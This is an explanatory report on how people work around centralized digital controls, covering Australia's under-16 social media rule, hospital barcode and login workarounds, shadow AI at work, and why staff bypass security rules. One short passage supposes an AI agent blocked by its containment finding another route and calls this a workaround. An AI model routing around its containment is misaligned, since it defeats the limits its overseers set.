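# Informal workarounds and the real reach of centralized digital control

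## What a workaround is and how to tell how far a control reaches

Centralized digital control means managing many people's access, records or penalties through a computer system under one authority. Examples include hospital record systems, workplace monitoring, national internet filters and age checks on social media. These systems tend to reach less far than their designs suggest, because some of the behaviour they target never passes through them, and people find ways around them when it does. Researchers in information systems and public administration have studied these methods since the 1980s, usually calling them "workarounds".

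Australia's minimum age for social media is a recent example of a control that is strict on paper. Since 10 December 2025, platforms including TikTok, Snapchat, Instagram and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop Australians under 16 from holding accounts. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed children aged 10 to 15 and their parents around that date, and surveyed about 1,000 of them again in March and April 2026. The share of children with at least one account on a restricted platform had fallen from 52.4% to 42.1%, according to eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026). Use of the platforms fell less, from almost 86% to just over 81%. A child can watch without logging in, as eSafety points out, or borrow somebody else's account.

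Evasion explains only part of this. Of the children who still had accounts, 50.2% reported that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37.1% that their account listed an age of 16 or over, and 18.2% that a platform had estimated their age wrongly (children could give more than one reason). Few had used a parent's help or a VPN, which disguises where a user is connecting from. eSafety suggests that most children had little need to get around the barrier because it was so low.

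The enforcement figures gave a different impression. In June 2026 the government said more than 5 million under-16 accounts had been removed, while announcing that it would double the maximum fine because too many children were still on social media (AdNews, *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban*, 2026). Both sets of figures can be right, because a count of removals doesn't show what share of under-16 accounts was removed. It leaves out the accounts nobody checked and the ones children opened afterwards.

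### Measuring reach

Access control is the part of a system that determines who may see or do what. Passwords, badges, fingerprint readers and age checks are examples. These controls can make two kinds of error. An age check gives a false negative, or missed case, when it passes a 14-year-old as 16, and a false positive, or wrongly flagged case, when it locks out a 17-year-old. The number of each depends on the accuracy of the check and on the base rate, which is how common the thing being searched for is in the population checked. Some controls only add friction, which makes an act slower, more expensive or harder but not impossible. Having to type a false year of birth adds very little friction.

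Real reach is the share of the targeted behaviour that a control changes. In the Australian figures, it is about a fifth for holding an account (10.3 points out of 52.4) and about a twentieth for using the platforms. The law covers only accounts, so the first number is the fairer test of the law, but a parent who hoped to see less TikTok at home will care about the second. Anyone estimating reach must first decide which behaviour is the target. Both estimates are rough because they rest on a simple before-and-after comparison, children's own reports, and the first few months of a new rule.

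### What counts as a workaround

The broadest definition in common use comes from Steven Alter, an information systems researcher who drew on some 300 articles, many of them about hospitals and office software. Alter (2014), in *Theory of Workarounds*, treats a workaround as a change that people make to an existing way of working, in pursuit of some goal, in order to get past or soften whatever they see as standing in the way. Four things have to be in place first:

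- a prescribed process, policy or set of practices;
- a goal, which may be the organization's or the person's own;
- an obstacle, or at least something that the person perceives as one;
- the ability to think of another way and carry it out.

The obstacle can be a breakdown, a missing feature or the rule itself, so the definition also covers controls that are working as intended. Alter wrote about organizations, and the Australian case fits only by extension, but the preconditions still sort it quite well. When a 13-year-old enters a false birth year, there is a rule, the child wants an account, the rule blocks it, and the false date gets around the block. Children whom no platform had asked about their age faced no obstacle, so their accounts are a different kind of gap in the control, not workarounds.

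Earlier, narrower definitions leave out much of this. *A chronology of definitions* treats Les Gasser's 1986 paper on computing and routine work as the start of the literature. Gasser had in mind people who use computing in ways it wasn't designed for, or who avoid it and get the work done by other means. For example, some engineers knew that their software gave wrong answers for pipes carrying hot fluid, so they entered the pipes as cold. Gasser's definition requires a computer and a job to finish. Campbell (2012), who studied local government leaders, drops the computer and adds a test of purpose. A superior must be able to enforce the rule, the rule must get in the way of local goals, and the response must break the rule while still serving the policy's purpose.

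Whether something counts as a workaround can depend on the definition, as an example Alter takes from insurance call centres shows. Operators had to enter a set of customer details before the software would give them a price, so they typed in dummy data. This is clearly a workaround under Gasser's and Alter's definitions. It probably fails Campbell's test, because the compulsory fields were meant to ensure complete and accurate data, and the dummy entries defeat that purpose.

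Alter's definition of a workaround excludes mistakes, because they are unintended, and attacks or sabotage by outsiders, who neither take part in the work nor manage it. It also excludes formal reform, which replaces the prescribed way of working, whereas a workaround leaves it in place. Exception routes should be excluded too. An exception route is an authorized way to override a control when it blocks something urgent, usually with a log entry and a later review. Hospitals call this "break-glass". A doctor who uses it properly is following the prescribed process, because the designers built it in.

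The line between workarounds and fraud is much harder to draw, and researchers disagree about it. Alter deliberately includes dishonest workarounds and gives two cases near the border. One is an accountant who does competent work by advising a client to split a contract in two to gain a tax deduction, and the other is a technician who lies by logging a personal error as "customer error". Cases such as medical coding fall between these two. After insurers in two New England states began to pay hospitals by diagnosis in the 1980s, the share of strokes that doctors coded under the more severe and better-paid label rose from 28% to 72%.

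Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019), in *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, would not count the coding case as a workaround. They reviewed 84 papers, found five incompatible families of definition, and proposed that a workaround must lead to the same goal as the blocked official path. No official path leads to payment for an illness the patient does not have. They also exclude the hospital employees who opened an American congresswoman's records after a gunman shot her, because they had no legitimate way to satisfy their curiosity. This test is tidier than Alter's, but applying it requires knowing what the person wanted. A nurse who gets past a privacy safeguard to treat a patient may leave the same traces as a colleague who does it to snoop.

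That difference matters a great deal for deciding whom to blame or what to repair, but less for estimating a control's reach, because the control has failed to govern the behaviour in both cases. This report therefore uses a working definition close to Alter's, in which a workaround is a deliberate departure from the prescribed way of doing something, made to get past an obstacle to a goal.

### Why the centre sees less than it thinks

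In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott offers an explanation for why such gaps keep appearing. To tax, conscript or police a population, a state has to make it "legible", or readable from a distance, so it imposes fixed surnames, standard measures, land registers and maps. These keep the few facts that officials need and drop the rest, and officials then start to treat the simplified picture as reality.

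Scott's opening example is German forestry. From the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony learned to measure a forest by its quantity of timber, then replanted forests to fit that measure, with trees of one species and one age in straight rows. The first generation grew well. Later ones did badly because the undergrowth, fallen wood and mixed species that the foresters had not counted had been keeping the soil fertile.

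Scott argues that formal schemes survive because people make up for what the plan leaves out, using practical local knowledge that the schemes do not record and often forbid. His evidence is the work-to-rule strike, in which employees do exactly what the regulations require and work slows to a crawl. If he is right, many workarounds keep systems running, and an authority that eliminated them all might have less control over results. But Scott chose grand schemes that went wrong, and he accepted that legibility also makes public health and welfare programmes possible. Most of his cases also predate networked computers, so they do not show whether cheap sensors and software now capture what clerks and surveyors missed.

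The birth date on a social media account stands in for a child's age because a computer can read it, but its accuracy depends on whoever typed it.

### Four questions

To judge how far a particular control reaches, it helps to follow the behaviour through the system and ask where it drops out.

1. Does the behaviour pass through the system at all? A drug order that a doctor gives aloud never reaches the software that would have checked the dose.
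2. Is the record truthful? When hospital staff share a password, the log names the wrong person.
3. Does anyone act on the record? Often this is up to an intermediary, a person such as a clerk, supervisor or police officer who stands between the central authority and the people it controls and who applies the rule. Intermediaries have discretion, the freedom to decide how or whether to apply it in a given case.
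4. Does the behaviour move elsewhere? Displacement is its movement to a place, person or channel that the system does not watch.

In 2013, Davison and Ou studied a hotel chain that failed on several of these at once, a case Alter retells. Head office limited email attachments on the staff network to a few megabytes and blocked social networking sites, which sales and marketing staff needed to reach customers. Employees quietly used the faster guest network instead. One marketing manager paid for a private VPN and worked from home, with the tacit support of an immediate boss and the hotel's general manager. The traffic no longer went through the network that head office restricted, and the local managers who might have enforced the policy preferred to keep it that way.

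Losses at successive stages multiply. Take an invented control aimed at 1,000 cases of some forbidden act. If 80% of them pass through the system, it covers 800. If 70% of those leave a truthful record, 560 remain, and if somebody acts on half of the truthful records, the control has acted on 280:

0.80 × 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.28

The control reaches little more than a quarter of its target, even though none of the three percentages looks disastrous on its own. If a quarter of those 280 people then carry on somewhere else, this displacement lowers the figure to 21%.

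This accounting method multiplies the stages, which works if each percentage is a share of the cases that passed the stage before. Published figures seldom come in that form. Suppose the 50% in the example referred to all 800 records, so that officials acted on 400. If they were good at spotting true records, all 400 could be true, giving a result of 40%. If they acted on all 240 false records, they would have acted on only 160 true ones, giving 16%. The same three percentages are compatible with both results, so a product of numbers from separate studies is at best a rough guide.

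Reach can also extend beyond the cases a control acts on. Drivers slow down near a speed camera that may be switched off, and people who expect a penalty may give up an activity that no system would have caught. Because of this deterrence, 28% is too low an estimate of real reach. Norms can also shift without a threat. Australian children face no penalty for having an account, yet in the eSafety survey the proportion who agreed that most kids their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, a much larger change than in their actual use.

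Measuring the behaviour itself before and after a rule avoids the multiplication. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) used playtime data from more than 2.4 billion game profiles to do this for the limit of 1.5 hours a day (3 on public holidays) that China placed on players under 18 in November 2019. The proportion playing heavily, over four hours a day on six days a week, rose from 0.77% in the eleven weeks before the rule to 0.88% afterwards. This rise was below the threshold the researchers had set in advance for practical importance, and many other countries saw a similar or larger rise over the same months.

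That is fairly strong evidence against a big overall effect, but the profiles belonged to players of all ages, so the totals could hide a real fall among minors. A flat total also can't show where the control failed. Children might have borrowed an adult's account (a false record) or moved to games whose makers ignored the rule (displacement), and each problem would need a different remedy. Zendle and colleagues looked for a surge of new accounts and found slightly fewer installations than before. A confident judgement about reach therefore needs both outcome data and the four questions.

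Controls can also apply to AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions in software or on the web. Containment is the set of limits on what an agent may reach or do, such as blocked sites, withheld permissions or an isolated computer. If an agent is blocked partway through a task and finds another route, its outward behaviour fits Alter's description, whether or not it has goals in the sense that a nurse or a hotel manager does.

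## Finding the workarounds that system logs miss

A system's log automatically records who signed in, what they opened or entered, and when. Many workarounds leave no entry in it, or leave one that looks normal, as when people share a password. Anyone checking how far a control reaches will probably still start with the log, because it is cheap and covers every user day and night.

Researchers can also look for workarounds by surveying staff, by interviewing and shadowing them, or by disguised observation. Shadowing means following someone through a shift and asking about what they do. In disguised observation, staff know that somebody is watching but not what the observer is counting.

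| Method | What it picks up | What it misses | Does it give a rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System logs | Overrides, odd timings, uploads over the organization's network | Anything done off the system, false entries that look valid, most reasons | Yes, for events the system records |
| Surveys | Habits that people will admit anonymously, across many workplaces | Workarounds nobody thought to ask about, people who don't reply | Yes, if the sample is sound |
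| Interviews and shadowing | Unfamiliar kinds of workaround, paper records, reasons | What people hide or no longer notice | Rarely |
| Disguised observation | What people do in front of the observer, whether or not they would mention it | What they do elsewhere, and often why | Yes, for the tasks observed |

Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, and much of it concerns one control, the barcode check on medication.

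### What logs record

In a barcode system, a nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug package before giving a drug, and the software compares both with the prescription. If they don't match, an alert appears. The nurse can override the alert, and the system logs the override.

*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, by Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), used these override logs in a study of five hospitals. Across nearly 308,000 administrations, nurses overrode alerts for 10.3% of medications and 4.2% of patients, according to Today's Hospitalist's *Study finds big gaps in barcode safety*. The researchers also watched nurses, interviewed staff and joined a hospital's "failure mode and effects analysis", in which staff list the ways a process could go wrong. Together, these methods identified 15 kinds of workaround and 31 causes, according to a US government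 summary, AHRQ PSNet's *Workarounds to barcode medication administration systems* (2011). In these workarounds, nurses skipped steps, did them in the wrong order or added unauthorized ones.

Several of the 15 workarounds would be hard to find in an override log. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Bar coded medication system has shortcomings* describes nurses attaching copies of patients' barcodes to computer equipment, scanners, doorjambs and their own belt rings. When a nurse scans one of these copies, the software finds a match and raises no alert, so the log shows a correct identification even though nobody has checked who is in the bed.

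So the 10.3% covers one kind of event and is little help in estimating the others. It also includes some overrides that were probably sensible, since the 31 causes include unreadable barcodes, faulty scanners and emergencies. The log alone may not distinguish these from careless ones. Patient Safety Solutions' *Workarounds Overriding Safety* (2016) makes this complaint about drug-dispensing cabinets on hospital wards, whose logs omit the reason for each override.

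More detailed logs can catch more, at least when somebody knows what the entries should have been. In *How Users Employ Workarounds in Software Forms*, Zaheri, Famelis and Syriani (2025) asked 15 volunteers to type prepared records into three simple programs that logged every keystroke and click. More than half of the records did not fit the form. One had an exam grade of 105, but the form accepted nothing above 100. Of 675 such records, the volunteers skipped the problem in only 22. In the rest, they changed the data, put it in a field meant for something else, explained it in a comment box or dropped part of it.

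The researchers could recognize these workarounds because they had written the original records. A university checking its own files has no such records to compare against, so a grade of 100 entered as a workaround looks like any other. Nearly all the volunteers had a computing background, and they had instructions to enter everything, so the experiment doesn't show how often people use workarounds on the job. Other researchers use software to compare the order of logged steps with the prescribed order. This can expose a step out of sequence, but only if the step happened in the system.

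### Following people through a shift

Koppel, Smith and colleagues (2015) argue in *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations* that analysing access rules and logs is not enough to understand how clinicians get around security. They interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers, spoke to 19 security and IT specialists, shadowed clinicians and gathered reports from medical discussion lists.

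Researchers found passwords on sticky notes in hospital after hospital. Whole units shared one password for a medical device and taped it to the device. Staff wrote the codes for locked emergency supply rooms on the doors so that colleagues who forgot them could still get supplies. At one hospital, clinicians put styrofoam cups over the sensors that signed them out when they walked away. At another, the most junior member of the team had to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard.

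Some of these habits put false information into the official record. A large city hospital required a doctor's thumbprint on each death certificate, but the scanner could recognize only one doctor's thumbprints, so that doctor signed every certificate, regardless of who had treated the patient. An auditor might notice the same name on every certificate, but it would be much harder to spot what nurses did at a hospital where the operating room was two minutes' walk from the preparation area. The nurses had to record the patient's arrival time to the minute, but the software rejected future times. So they stayed logged in with the monitor off, took the patient down the hall, and came back to enter the time, which left a log showing a nurse at the computer while that nurse was somewhere else.

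Staff also kept shadow records, private notes used alongside the official system. Doctors had "shadow notes", and nurses carried a "nurse's brain", a single page listing the tasks for all their patients, sometimes with remarks they would not want in the formal record. Hospitals told nurses to discard paper notes that were not in the electronic system. An investigator who reads only the electronic record will not learn that staff also worked from private notes.

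Koppel and colleagues found that most workplaces neither punish nor notice these practices, and often teach them as the correct way to work. If so, incident reports won't reveal them either, because staff don't report what they consider normal. Some staff also work around the reporting itself. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review by Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2013), includes a study of nurses who avoided having to report errors by redefining what an error was.

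The 2015 paper is good evidence that workarounds happen but weak evidence of how often, because it describes dozens of them without measuring their frequency. Some of its stories are second-hand, and a researcher collecting examples will remember a striking one, such as the styrofoam cup, better than an ordinary sign-out.

Interviews and observation can also reveal different workarounds in the same place. In *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, Boonstra, Jonker and colleagues (2021) studied a department of a Dutch hospital that had used its record system for over two years. They identified 11 workarounds, four through observation and seven only through interviews, partly because they observed just six people, for about an hour each, and none was a nurse. They learned only from an interview that a nurse detached the barcode scanner from its noisy trolley at night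 to avoid waking patients.

Login sharing was harder to establish. The researchers never saw it, and most interviewees denied doing it, but five members of the support team said it happened. People who help others use a system, or fix the problems they cause, can describe a forbidden practice without admitting to it themselves.

Recent interviews suggest that hospitals have not solved these problems. Thompson, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Your imaging may be stone-cold normal, but if they look sick*, interviewed 12 American clinicians during 2024. A doctor who worked at several hospitals kept all the passwords in a notebook. Another used FaceTime on a personal iPhone when the official video service failed, and added that this was probably not something to say on the record. One nurse taught new colleagues which equipment often failed and how to get around it, and described hiding infusion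 pumps in cabinets because technicians would take them away for software updates. The technicians might record a hidden pump simply as one they could not find.

### Asking many people at once

To measure how common a forbidden practice is, researchers need answers from many people, and those answers should be anonymous. For *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records*, Hassidim, Korach and colleagues (2017) asked medical staff and students four questions online. Of the 299 who answered, 220 (73.6%) said they had received a colleague's login details at some point, including all 45 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 38 of the 66 nurses.

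The researchers asked people whether anyone had ever shared a password with them, because they thought that asking whether people had shared their own would suggest guilt and put them off. This probably produced franker answers, but the question counts people who received passwords, so a doctor who gives one password to ten students can produce ten positive replies. "Ever" also covers a whole career, so a senior doctor may have been remembering an internship. The 73.6% figure for positive replies doesn't show what share of today's log entries carry the wrong name. A question about the past week would give a better estimate.

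The sample is a bigger problem. Hassidim and colleagues sent a Hebrew questionnaire to people they worked with and posted it in Facebook groups for medical staff. They estimate that about 2,500 people saw it, so only about 12% answered. The true share of those 2,500 who had ever received a login could be anywhere from about 9%, if none of the people who didn't answer had received one, to 97%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey results can't be used to narrow the range. The researchers acknowledge that people interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply.

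The answers are more useful for showing where to look for workarounds. Among students, 77% said one reason was that their duties required an account and they had none of their own, compared with 28% of working staff. A hospital could check this against its own list of accounts. If students work on a ward for weeks before they receive a login, their entries are probably recorded under someone else's name.

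A better sample takes much more effort. For their own survey, Thompson and colleagues recruited clinicians in the United States, Britain and Canada through a paid research platform. They tested applicants on basic life support and removed people whose answers did not match the job they claimed, such as American nurses who said they prescribed drugs. They kept 303 of 788 responses. Of these clinicians, 37% thought that two-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity after the password, impedes care, compared with 6% for badges. These are opinions about the controls, not measures of how often people evade them, but a hospital looking for workarounds could reasonably start with the login method its staff dislike most.

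### Counting workarounds on the ward

A Dutch study from 2014 to 2016 used disguised observation to measure how often nurses used workarounds. Eight Dutch hospitals had barcode systems when the researchers planned the study, and four took part, each with different software. Three pharmacy students accompanied nurses as they gave out medication.

In the study's protocol, *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* (2017), van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues planned to tell the ward, as a cover story, that the observer was there to monitor how well the medication distribution system performed, so that nurses would not change how they used the scanner. Observers had to pass a written exam and spend a week practising on a ward, and the team discarded the practice data. After each round, the researchers compared the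 observer's notes with a printout of the patient's prescriptions and with the ward's written procedures, and counted a departure from those procedures as a workaround.

*Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020) gives the full count. The students watched 272 nurses give 5,793 doses to 1,230 patients and saw at least one workaround in 3,633 of the doses, or 62.7%. The researchers had assumed a rate of 8% when planning the size of the study.

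| Kind of workaround | Administrations | Share of the 3,633 | Share of all 5,793 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural, such as scanning nothing at all | 1,307 | 36% | 23% |
| Patient scanning, such as a patient with no wristband | 1,017 | 28% | 18% |
| Medication scanning, such as scanning for several patients at once or ignoring an alert | 400 | 11% | 7% |
| All others | 909 | 25% | 16% |

Ignored alerts, the events most like those in the American override logs, fall in a group that makes up 7% of all administrations, not far from the 10.3% in the 2008 study. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the countries, software and definitions differ, but it suggests how an override log could be accurate and still leave out most of nurses' workarounds.

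An earlier paper from the same study, *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018), reports the same 5,793 administrations, but its abstract gives the rate of workarounds as 66%, without a count to support it. The later figure is safer to quote, since 3,633 divided by 5,793 is 62.7%.

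The rate also depends on what each ward's rules said. In one hospital, the procedure for a sleeping patient was to leave the medicine at the bedside, register it as given and check at 2 a.m. A nurse who followed this procedure created a false record without breaking the rules. The protocol's list of workarounds also includes a nurse who is interrupted and forgets a patient, which is a mistake rather than a deliberate departure. The 62.7% is best read as the share of administrations that broke the ward's rules, most of them probably on purpose.

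Observers can tire and miss things, and nurses who know somebody is watching may take more care than usual. Both would make the true rate higher than the count. The method is also expensive and covers only what happens in front of the observer, so it would miss a password that a doctor gives a nurse over the phone.

A hospital can estimate its total number of workarounds by observing a small sample of rounds and comparing the results with the log for the same rounds. Suppose observers see 120 workarounds on a ward and the log flags 20 of them. The log is catching one in six, so 3,000 flags over a year would suggest about 18,000 workarounds. This estimate works only if the proportion stays the same from shift to shift and every flag marks a real workaround.

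### Workload, errors and the odds ratio

The Dutch researchers also looked for conditions associated with more workarounds. The number of patients per nurse had the strongest association, with an adjusted odds ratio of 5.61 for six or more patients compared with five or fewer.

The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. With six or more patients per nurse, 2,221 administrations involved a workaround and 405 did not. With five or fewer, the numbers were 1,412 and 1,755:

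(2,221 ÷ 405) ÷ (1,412 ÷ 1,755) = 5.48 ÷ 0.805 ≈ 6.8

Workarounds occurred in 85% of administrations on the busier shifts and 45% on the others, so they were almost twice as likely on the busier shifts. The odds ratio of almost seven does not mean they were almost seven times as likely, because an odds ratio is much larger than the ratio of the percentages when an event is this common.

The published 5.61 differs from 6.8 because it comes from a statistical model that adjusts for ward type, time and day, kind of drug and several other factors. The model also accounts for each nurse appearing many times in the data. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.90 to 10.83, so the link is fairly clear but its size is uncertain.

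Workarounds occurred in 94% of administrations on the evening round, against 54% on the first round of the morning (adjusted odds ratio 3.60). They were also more common on Mondays than on Sundays (2.59). Experience made almost no difference (1.03), which counts against the idea that untrained newcomers caused the problem.

Van der Veen and colleagues suggest that nurses under pressure leave out steps that take time. This is plausible, but the association doesn't establish it, because nobody assigned nurses to busy or quiet wards at random. Two of the hospitals averaged six and seven patients per nurse, and the other two averaged four and five. Each had its own software and procedures, and the model does not include the hospital as a factor. The model does allow for differences between wards, which should account for some of the variation between hospitals, but part of the 5.61 could still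 reflect clumsy software in a hospital that also had fewer nurses per patient. The researchers call for trials of changes such as giving the medication rounds to pharmacy technicians.

The same caution applies to harm. In their 2018 paper, van der Veen and colleagues found that medication errors were more likely when there were workarounds, with an adjusted odds ratio of 3.06 (95% confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78). Skipping a scan could let a wrong dose through, but 78% of the errors were omissions, where the patient did not get a prescribed drug, and an interruption might make a nurse both skip the scan and forget the drug. The protocol also counts departures from either the prescription or hospital procedure as errors, so one act might qualify as both a workaround and an error. The association is a good reason to worry about workarounds, but a hospital can't use it to work out how many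 errors it would prevent by stopping them.

### When the behaviour leaves the network

"Shadow AI" is the use of AI tools at work without the employer's approval. It is harder to find than a skipped barcode because an employee can do it on a personal phone. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues interviewed 32 executives and managers between December 2025 and April 2026. The interviewees came from 27 Australian organizations that run communications, energy, water and sewerage services, where regulators expect operators to know what their systems do. The researchers chose interviews because they thought logs, surveys and incident data could not reveal the practice on their own.

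Participants from 26 of the 27 organizations reported shadow AI, mostly for drafting and summarizing documents, research and some coding. It often continued after the employer supplied an approved tool. The remaining organization reported no observed use and attributed this to having blocked unapproved tools early. That may be right, but managers would also have seen no use if staff had switched to their phones.

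Monitoring caught a good deal. One organization's data loss prevention software, which flags sensitive material leaving the network, raised more than 1,300 alerts within a month. Another organization's logs showed staff uploading large numbers of documents to ChatGPT. But participants pointed out that an employee can photograph a screen, and several warned that a ban would push people onto devices the employer can't monitor. Many organizations therefore preferred to monitor use and talk to staff rather than block access. If logged use falls after a ban, the log alone can't show whether people stopped or switched to unmonitored devices.

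Some shadow AI runs inside approved software and still goes unnoticed. Suppliers switch on new AI features in products the organization has already approved, sometimes with little warning. The log then shows an authorized person using an authorized program on data they are allowed to open. In one participant's example, an AI analysis revealed a colleague's pay without breaking any access rule.

The interviews can miss workarounds too, because senior people were mostly describing what others did. One put use at "close to 80 or 90% of people", but this was an impression, not a measurement. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues accept that they may have missed front-line practices. No participant knew of staff secretly running AI agents, but this more reassuring finding is open to the same doubt, and some of the organizations had administrators who could install software without asking anyone. An anonymous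 survey of ordinary staff, covering the past week and including personal phones, would be a fairly cheap way to test both the estimate of use and the finding about agents.

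## Finding out why people bypass a control and choosing a response

*Learning from “Shadow Security”* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) describes an employee who joined a new team and used colleagues' passwords because setting up their own access took about four months. The access came shortly before the employee left. *Users Are Not the Enemy* (Adams and Sasse, 1999) describes an employee at another organization who had a working account but borrowed colleagues' passwords for certain transactions, so that somebody else would be blamed if anything went wrong. In both cases the log would show a valid account but the wrong person. Issuing accounts on the first day would have solved only the first problem.

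### Two causes

Alter's theory of workarounds is based on a distinction between two causes. Either an obstacle stops people from doing the job the way they prefer, or their goals and incentives differ from those of the people they answer to. Both can be present at once, but an obstacle is enough by itself, even when everybody wants the same result.

If the cause is an obstacle, the organization should try to remove it or make it easier to deal with, since a penalty does neither. If the cause is a conflict of goals, an easier procedure won't help much. The employee who wanted colleagues to take the blame, for example, had no trouble signing in. For such conflicts, Alter (2015), in *A Workaround Design System for Anticipating, Designing, and/or Preventing Workarounds*, points to rewards and monitoring, because people are less likely to consider an inappropriate workaround when their interests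 match the organization's, and better control systems make an opportunistic one easier to notice.

Some obstacles are deliberate. In one of the cases Alter collected, nursing-home software blocked excessive doses of medication. Staff entered several smaller doses of the same drug to reach the amount the doctor had ordered, instead of discussing it with the pharmacist or the doctor. They presumably wanted the patient to get the right treatment, as the designers did, but removing the block would remove the check on excessive doses. A quicker way to reach the pharmacist would be a better remedy.

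An investigator can ask people what would have happened if they had followed the rule, and then test the answer. For example, a company could give one team its accounts on the first day while the other teams still wait. If borrowed logins disappear only in that team, the delay was probably the main cause. Timing is another clue. The Dutch nurses' workarounds were more common on shifts with more patients per nurse, which suggests time pressure more than bad faith. Secrecy is a weaker clue to motive, because people also hide well-meant violations, as did the nurse who kept infusion pumps in cabinets.

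Ignorance can be mistaken for either cause. One employee told Adams and Sasse that a stranger would be unlikely to guess a wife's maiden name. The employee didn't know that attackers use software to try long lists of names and words. Training helps with this kind of mistake, but does little for someone who understands the rule and can't follow it.

### What a rule costs the people who follow it

Adams and Sasse argued against a common view among security departments that users break password rules because they are careless. They collected 139 questionnaires, about half from one technology company, and interviewed 30 people there and at a construction company. Half the respondents said they wrote passwords down, and the other half left the question blank, so the true share could be higher.

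Employees at the two companies objected to opposite password rules because neither matched how they worked. The technology company required individual passwords for work that people did as a group, and employees wanted shared ones. A department at the construction company used group passwords for personal information such as email, and employees there wanted their own. Adams and Sasse also found that getting around one rule lowered people's respect for the others, which led to more password sharing.

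Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, developed this into a general account of how employees decide whether to follow security policies. They interviewed 17 people at two large commercial organizations and found that the decision depended largely on the burdens and benefits people experienced or expected. The "compliance budget" is the limited amount of effort a person will put into security. According to the slides in SoS-VO's *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, the burden people perceive matters more than the burden an observer could measure, and it builds up from one task to the next.

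If that is right, people may ignore one rule because of the effort other rules demand. Someone who has spent the morning on password resets and failed connections may skip an encryption step that takes ten seconds. An organization that examines each control separately will find each one reasonable and miss their combined burden. The idea is plausible, but 17 interviews can't show where the limit lies. Without a way to measure it, a manager can blame an exhausted budget for almost any violation after the fact.

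Kirlappos and colleagues studied a larger sample, 118 employees of a multinational in the United States and Britain, and found that many who broke the rules still tried to be secure. All 118 understood that the information they handled was sensitive, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. When the official method didn't work for them, employees made up their own, which the researchers call "shadow security".

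| Problem | Interviewees who reported it | Example of a response |
|---|---|---|
| A security measure blocked the task | 53 | Asking the sender to change a file's extension so that it would get through |
| Following the rule slowed the work | 47 | Copying files to an unencrypted memory stick, then deleting them |
| IT support or account set-up was too slow | 38 | Using a colleague's account (13 people) |
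| There were too many passwords to remember | 37 | Writing them down and trying to protect the paper |
| Systems did not adapt when circumstances changed | 28 | Letting a colleague into one's email during a month's absence |

These substitutes could be much weaker than their users believed, and Kirlappos and colleagues give the memory stick as an example of this false sense of security. Line managers often went along with such practices because they too cared more about getting the work done. The three managers in the sample said they had received no security training. Some employees had reported problems through official channels, and eight said nothing seemed to come of it.

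The counts are useful for deciding what to fix first, but they aren't rates for the whole company. The interviewees were the first to answer an item in the staff newsletter, and they were paid about $40 each. The head of information security had encouraged staff to respond, and people who cared about security may have been more likely to volunteer. The interviewers also didn't press anyone to describe violations, so the true numbers could be higher.

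### When ignoring advice is rational

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, went further and argued that ordinary internet users are usually right to ignore security advice. Everyone who follows the advice pays for it in time every day, while only the few who would otherwise have become victims benefit. By Herley's test, advice is worth following only if

cost of following it < Δp × H

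where Δp is the reduction in a person's yearly chance of becoming a victim and H is the harm a victim suffers. Take an attack that hits 1% of users a year and costs each victim 10 hours to clear up. The average loss is 0.01 × 10 hours, or six minutes a year, which is about one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that wastes more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly.

Herley applied the same reasoning to phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into giving away their passwords. He put American losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online. Thirty-three cents is less than three minutes' pay at the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. If each of those adults spent one minute a day checking web addresses, and their time was worth twice the minimum wage, the checking would cost $15.9 billion a year, about 265 times the losses.

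Warnings can also fail to protect users. Browsers show a certificate error when they can't confirm a site's identity. As far as Herley could determine, every certificate error that users saw was a false positive. Attackers avoided the warning by not using certificates at all. People who clicked through had learned from experience that nothing bad would happen.

The phishing calculation overstates the benefit of the advice by assuming that following it would prevent every loss. But it could also understate the benefit, because it uses losses that occurred while some people were taking precautions, and those losses might have grown if everybody had stopped. Herley would answer that most people already ignored the advice without apparent harm. He acknowledged that good data on successful attacks were scarce and that much of the advice does bring some benefit.

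The argument is harder to apply inside an organization. Herley's users had little to lose because banks refunded most stolen money. A careless employee may lose nothing either, but the employer, a customer or a patient may lose a great deal. Skipping the precaution can therefore be rational for the employee but bad for everyone else. An obstacle can turn into a conflict of goals in this way, especially if managers judge staff on output alone.

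A case from Koppel and colleagues' 2015 study of hospital workarounds shows how to do the calculation for a workplace control. A clinic's dictation system signed users out after five minutes, and signing back in took one minute. One doctor estimated that this used up almost 1.5 hours of a 14-hour day:

1.5 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.107, or about 11% of working time

At a minute each, that is close to 90 logins, or about one every nine minutes. The figure is one doctor's estimate, made while complaining, and nobody timed it. But even if the true figure were half that, the control would still take up more than 5% of the day, and a clinic with 20 such doctors would lose about 15 hours of doctors' time daily.

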